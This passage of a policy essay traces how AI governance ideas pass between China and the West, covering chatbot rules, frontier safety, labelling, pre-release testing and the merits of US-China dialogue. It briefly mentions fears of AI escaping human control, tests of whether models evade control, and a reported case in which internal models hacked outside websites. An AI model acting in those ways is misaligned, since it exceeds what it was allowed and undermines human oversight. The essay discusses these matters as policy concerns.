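The CAC instead limited the rule to *continuing* emotional interaction and excluded customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. SB 243 similarly excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or internal research. There is no known record of where the Chinese list came from. A drafter could have adapted it from the Californian one, but Chinese companies also had obvious reasons to ask for these exclusions.

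The two enforcement systems have little in common. California relies mostly on lawsuits by injured users. China requires a safety assessment before a service launches, and app stores must check that the provider has filed it. According to Just Security, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-made characters when the rule took effect on 15 July 2026, after about ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Many smaller apps carried on as before.

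The route by which concerns about companion chatbots reached China is partly documented, but there is no documented route for the remedies. Singer and Sheehan give a credible account of how the Character.AI case reached the framework, though they give no names. SB 243 may have shaped the Chinese rule, but this is unproven, and domestic influences better explain the reminders and the limits on minors.

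### Frontier safety

Some AI scientists fear that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. For years it was unclear whether anyone influential in China agreed. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the concern from a few Chinese scientists to the party leadership. The concern is hard to trace because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Chinese officials also use it for censorship and cybersecurity.

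In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence warning that a system able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Sheehan notes that these arguments were already common abroad. The paper was important because of Gao's position. He sat on several government advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In September 2021 an expert committee at the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control.

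Neither document had much visible effect on regulation. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis did require security assessments, but their purpose was to control content and protect users' economic and social rights.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led to open discussion of the subject. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a day-long forum on frontier safety, where prominent Chinese computer scientists met Western ones. The most prominent Chinese voice was Andrew Yao, who spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award for his work there and moved to Tsinghua in 2004. That October he and Xue joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that warned of possible human extinction and asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Soon afterwards Yao and three other Chinese scientists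 signed a joint statement at the first International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, recommended red lines for AI development, and its signatories also included the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Party documents began to use similar language. In October 2023 Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan argues that this meant large-scale threats to the public, because the phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, while the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Official commentary was less consistent. One explainer mentioned jobs and privacy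 but not catastrophic risks, while an article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

Xue is the best candidate for a documented link between foreign researchers and Chinese policy, because he chaired a committee that advised a ministry and also wrote with Hinton and Bengio. But the dates limit how much the international meetings can explain. His committee had written about human control two years before the first dialogue, and Xi's initiative may have repeated the committee's phrase. If foreign work inspired that phrase, it must have done so before the dialogues began, probably through research that Chinese scientists were reading.

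Sheehan also gives domestic reasons for the change. Senior scientists have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate, so the worries of a few eminent people could spread widely. Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, which gave them reason to attend Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and sign its declaration, whether or not they shared those worries. Party leaders had long called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable", apparently thinking of national security and China's control over its own technology. They worried at least as much about falling behind the United States, and policy advisers often repeated a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

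By 2025 Xi was warning the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI, and Framework 2.0 dealt with both loss of human control and dependence on chatbots. The foreign contribution to this concern among the scientists and advisers is well established. The claim that they then persuaded the leadership is an inference, though a reasonable one given their positions. "Borrowing" does not quite describe the later part of the story, since Yao and Xue helped write the international statements that Chinese officials could then read.

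Sheehan suggested in 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a strong sign that the Chinese government took these risks seriously. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to serve as that counterpart internationally. The idea almost certainly came from the foreign institutes, which were barely a year old. But the association is a network of existing Chinese organisations, whereas Britain and the United States set up their institutes inside government.

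## Whether Chinese ideas reach Western rules, and whether to engage

Chinese experts have read widely in Western debates about AI, and some of what they read reached Chinese regulators. Evidence of Chinese ideas reaching Western rules is harder to find. Sheehan's Carnegie articles do not name a Western drafter who took a clause from a Chinese rule. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wrote that Chinese policy experts have no trouble adapting good American ideas and that Americans should be willing to do the same, which suggests that he thinks Western borrowing from China is rare.

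### Labels and testing before release

Labelling is a natural place to look for Chinese influence, because China had binding rules on it before the European Union or California did. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to add machine-readable marks to the output. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the result is artificial. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free detection tool.

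The dates allow for some Chinese influence. The European Commission proposed the deepfake disclosure requirement in April 2021, nine months before the CAC's draft on deep synthesis but well after China's 2019 rule on audio and video. EU negotiators added the machine-readable mark later, when China's watermark requirement was already in force. California's legislators cannot have copied China's current labelling rules, which came out six months after their law, but they could have read the earlier ones.

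That shows only an opportunity for influence, though. Combining a hidden mark with a visible notice is a fairly obvious design, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Evidence that the idea came from China would have to come from the drafting papers: the Act's recitals and impact assessment, the European Parliament's amendments, and California's committee analyses and hearings. Without a search of those papers for references to Chinese rules, the question is unchecked, and the lack of evidence is not a negative finding.

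In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their release. The programme loosely resembles China's requirement that companies give officials access to generative models before launch, but a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion from the same month, traces the order to an American event. In April Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was too great a cybersecurity threat to release publicly, and members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent.

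The idea was also older than Mythos. Mark MacCarthy, in Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023), noted that OpenAI had lobbied for licensing that summer and that Microsoft's president had testified for it in the Senate. A group of AI researchers had made a similar case in a report. These sources are enough to explain the American interest in testing without a Chinese source.

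There has been at least one contact through which ideas could travel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October 2026 post from an account run by China's state broadcaster, reports a conversation with Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. He suggested that California could start building trust and institutions with China while Washington moved more slowly. The post mentions no Chinese provision that he wanted to adopt.

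### China as a spur and as an argument

China can affect Western AI policy without anyone copying a Chinese rule. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's moves to regulate AI a "wake up call". He was using Beijing's speed to urge Congress to act faster, and a law Congress passed for that reason might contain no Chinese ideas.

Trump used China as an argument against acting. Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the president cancelled a first version of his AI order hours before the signing ceremony, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The version he signed two weeks later gave the government thirty days for testing instead of ninety. If fear of China explains the change, the most concrete Chinese effect on an American AI measure was to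 weaken it. The threat in this argument was Chinese companies, and Chinese regulation played no part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned similarly in September, saying that the United States could not pause AI development because the Chinese would not.

### The case for learning

Sheehan replies that opponents of regulation have overlooked China, which largely caught up with the United States during four years when it had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world. The rules did slow companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 model was good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks.

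Sheehan denies that regulation caused this. He gives more weight to research talent, capital and computing power, and notes that American companies have since used their advantage in capital and computing power to regain some of their lead. His example refutes the claim that a country with heavy AI rules must fall behind, but it cannot show how much faster Chinese companies would have moved without the rules. Catching up under such rules may also be easier than staying ahead.

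He wants Americans to study how China regulates, which he thinks they can separate from the censorship it serves. Chinese officials describe their approach as "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, reuse the tools of earlier rules, and leave many details to technical standards that companies, researchers and officials shape together. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) gives the algorithm registry as the main example of a reusable tool. Agencies that do not coordinate may have to invent a new tool each time.

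Officials at first understood little of the technology, but Sheehan thinks that years of writing tests and reviewing the results have given them a much better grasp of it and made their enforcement more reasonable. He sees the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff have tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the nearest American equivalent.

MacCarthy's essay is useful because it includes questions a Western official could put to a Chinese one. One is why the CAC narrowed its generative AI rule in 2023. The April draft covered research and development, while the July version covered only services offered to the public. MacCarthy supposes that the CAC wanted to avoid slowing innovation, but he asks whether it can still tell if developers behave safely before release. This matters more now than when he wrote, because in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic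 disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, and a rule that applies only from public launch might miss such an incident.

He would also ask why the CAC holds the company that offers a service responsible for illegal output, rather than the developer of the underlying model or the user who tricks the model. American and European law had not settled who is responsible, and the question arises for fraud and child abuse material as much as for political speech.

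Some ideas from Chinese courts and scholars are worth a look. Contributors to ChinaFile describe a Hangzhou company that decided AI could do much of a supervisor's work, offered him a lower-paid post and dismissed him when he refused it. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would fine companies at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. It would also require providers of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, to let users withdraw their authorisation.

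### The case for influence

If Chinese regulators and their advisers absorb foreign ideas, foreign researchers have a way to affect Chinese policy, which is a reason to engage even if they expect to learn nothing. With deepfakes and companion chatbots, foreign material helped define the problem, but the remedies had closer precedents in China. A foreign scholar probably has a better chance of convincing Chinese experts that a risk is real than of getting a clause adopted.

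Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET, favours that kind of persuasion. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes her view that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it. Her example is one of the July incidents, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to begin their talks with China by giving a technical briefing on the attack and then taking questions.

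### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his plan for such exchanges "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because it believes its security requires this, whatever the other country does. He doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible at present and would treat them as a bonus. Talks would still help make systems safer in both countries, which matters because an accident in one country could cause harm in others. They would also let each government see what precautions the other takes. Without that information, leaders are likely to assume their rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

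In practice, the two sides would share warnings about new threats and methods for testing models, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Non-official experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in talks known as Track 2 dialogues. Because a test can reveal how to build the capability being tested, Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure either gain that precisely, so the figures illustrate his principle but would not settle a hard case.

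Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the officials have thought hard about it. Such a conversation tests competence better than intentions, since officials may understand a danger and still decide to accept it. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

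### Where the official talks stand

US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 ended after one unproductive round. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try again. By 24 September, China's commerce ministry had announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that Xi's visit to Washington that week led to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and plans for another AI dialogue in November.

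American expectations for that dialogue were close to Sheehan's proposal. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's post was more about definitions. It called for the governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report.

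Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of verifying this and does not say whether the separate November session on AI took place. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

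### Objections to engagement

MacCarthy takes seriously the worry that public meetings with Chinese regulators could make censorship look normal. China's generative AI rule requires companies to "uphold core socialist values", and he doubts that officials could set the subject of speech aside. He still thinks the information is worth the risk, because China had working rules while Western governments were debating theirs. That argument was stronger in 2023, before the EU had passed its Act. However, officials can read translated Chinese rules without the legitimising effect of a public meeting.

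The CAC is a particularly awkward partner because it is part government agency and part Communist Party institution, so its decisions may reflect party priorities more than professional judgement. Brookings' essay recommends also talking to the science ministry, CAICT and Tsinghua University's AI governance institute. They are sensible choices because the CAC relies heavily on outside advice, but their staff cannot speak for the CAC, and the ministry and CAICT are themselves part of the government.

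A tool may also work differently in another political system, as the contrast between New York's directory of algorithms and China's registry shows. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan point out that some Chinese requirements are so vague that regulators can use them to demand whatever changes they want. This power over companies is part of what makes the Chinese approach flexible, but Sheehan does not want American officials to have it. He would borrow only particular regulatory tools. Even that may be difficult, since the next administration can reverse the narrow rules that American agencies write. For example, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan note that requirements to explain credit decisions made by algorithms changed between the first Trump administration and Biden's.

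In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's written rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state wants the industry to grow. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is not very committed to strict regulation. If she is right, the written rules can mislead anyone who tries to learn from them. Sheehan's central example would also be much weaker, because China would have caught up under rules that officials applied gently.

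The delays that Sheehan describes suggest that the burden was real, at least for political content. Both accounts can be true if officials are strict about content but lenient about harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, which in Zhang's view had not yet threatened political stability. In that case, China would have the least experience enforcing rules against the harms that Western regulators most want to learn about. This may be changing under its newer rules, since two of the largest apps shut down their user-made characters when the chatbot rule took effect. Either way, a visiting official should ask what happened to companies that broke a rule as well as what the rule requires. Zhang wants more dialogue with China because she fears that lenient regulation could lead to accidents.

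RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that talks about safety could also help China build more capable AI. Training a model on human ratings can instil party ideology as easily as democratic values. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. Developers can also use a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks to train that skill. This last example directly challenges Sheehan, because tests for dangerous capabilities are among the things he most wants to share.

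RAND recommends talking mainly about non-technical subjects, which Sheehan accepts as a fallback. Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but RAND thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches, and earlier meetings between experts helped make this possible. American officials withheld the same technology from Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep safer weapons at higher readiness.

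The Center for American Progress goes much further than RAND and wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It sees possible benefits even if only the United States publishes, since Chinese developers might build the methods into models that anyone can download. The two disagree partly about whether a stronger Chinese competitor or an uncontrollable Chinese model is the greater danger.

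Finally, critics suspect that Beijing will use the talks as "performative cover" for complaints about American limits on chip exports. The ChinaFile contributor who reports this view concedes it may be true, and notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Holding the first 2026 dialogue inside trade consultations does little to ease the suspicion. But the contributor also cites the two countries' late 2024 joint statement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control to show that narrow agreements are possible. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for chips. There is little sign of such a trade so far, since the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

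### Choices for a researcher

Someone who wants to follow Chinese policy before it becomes law can start with reports from CAICT and Tsinghua's institute, which show what the regulators' advisers are considering. Drafts from the standards committee TC260 show what companies may have to do. Scholars' drafts are a less certain guide, but the privacy law is an encouraging precedent. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the entire legislative process, and the 2021 law bears some similarity to his text. A list of research topics published by the China University of Political Science and Law in March 2026 may indicate what comes next. Limits on the behaviour of AI agents are at the top of the list.

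Anyone who hopes to change a rule has little time once the draft is out. The CAC took comments on the chatbot rule for less than a month. A researcher would do better to publish relevant work earlier, preferably in Chinese, while the drafters are still consulting experts. Technical standards can leave more time. The one on generative AI safety took about eighteen months to go from first draft to final national standard.

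Incident reporting is a good subject for a first meeting. China's early AI regulations all require some form of it, so Chinese experts have practical experience to offer, and both sides can discuss it without revealing how to build a better model. RAND also considers risk management frameworks and red lines for dangerous behaviour relatively safe topics. Researchers should be more careful with detailed tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and with unpublished research on how models work internally. They can describe their general approach to testing without sharing the tests themselves. When it is unclear whether a method mainly improves safety, RAND's caution is the better default, because nobody can take back a disclosure.
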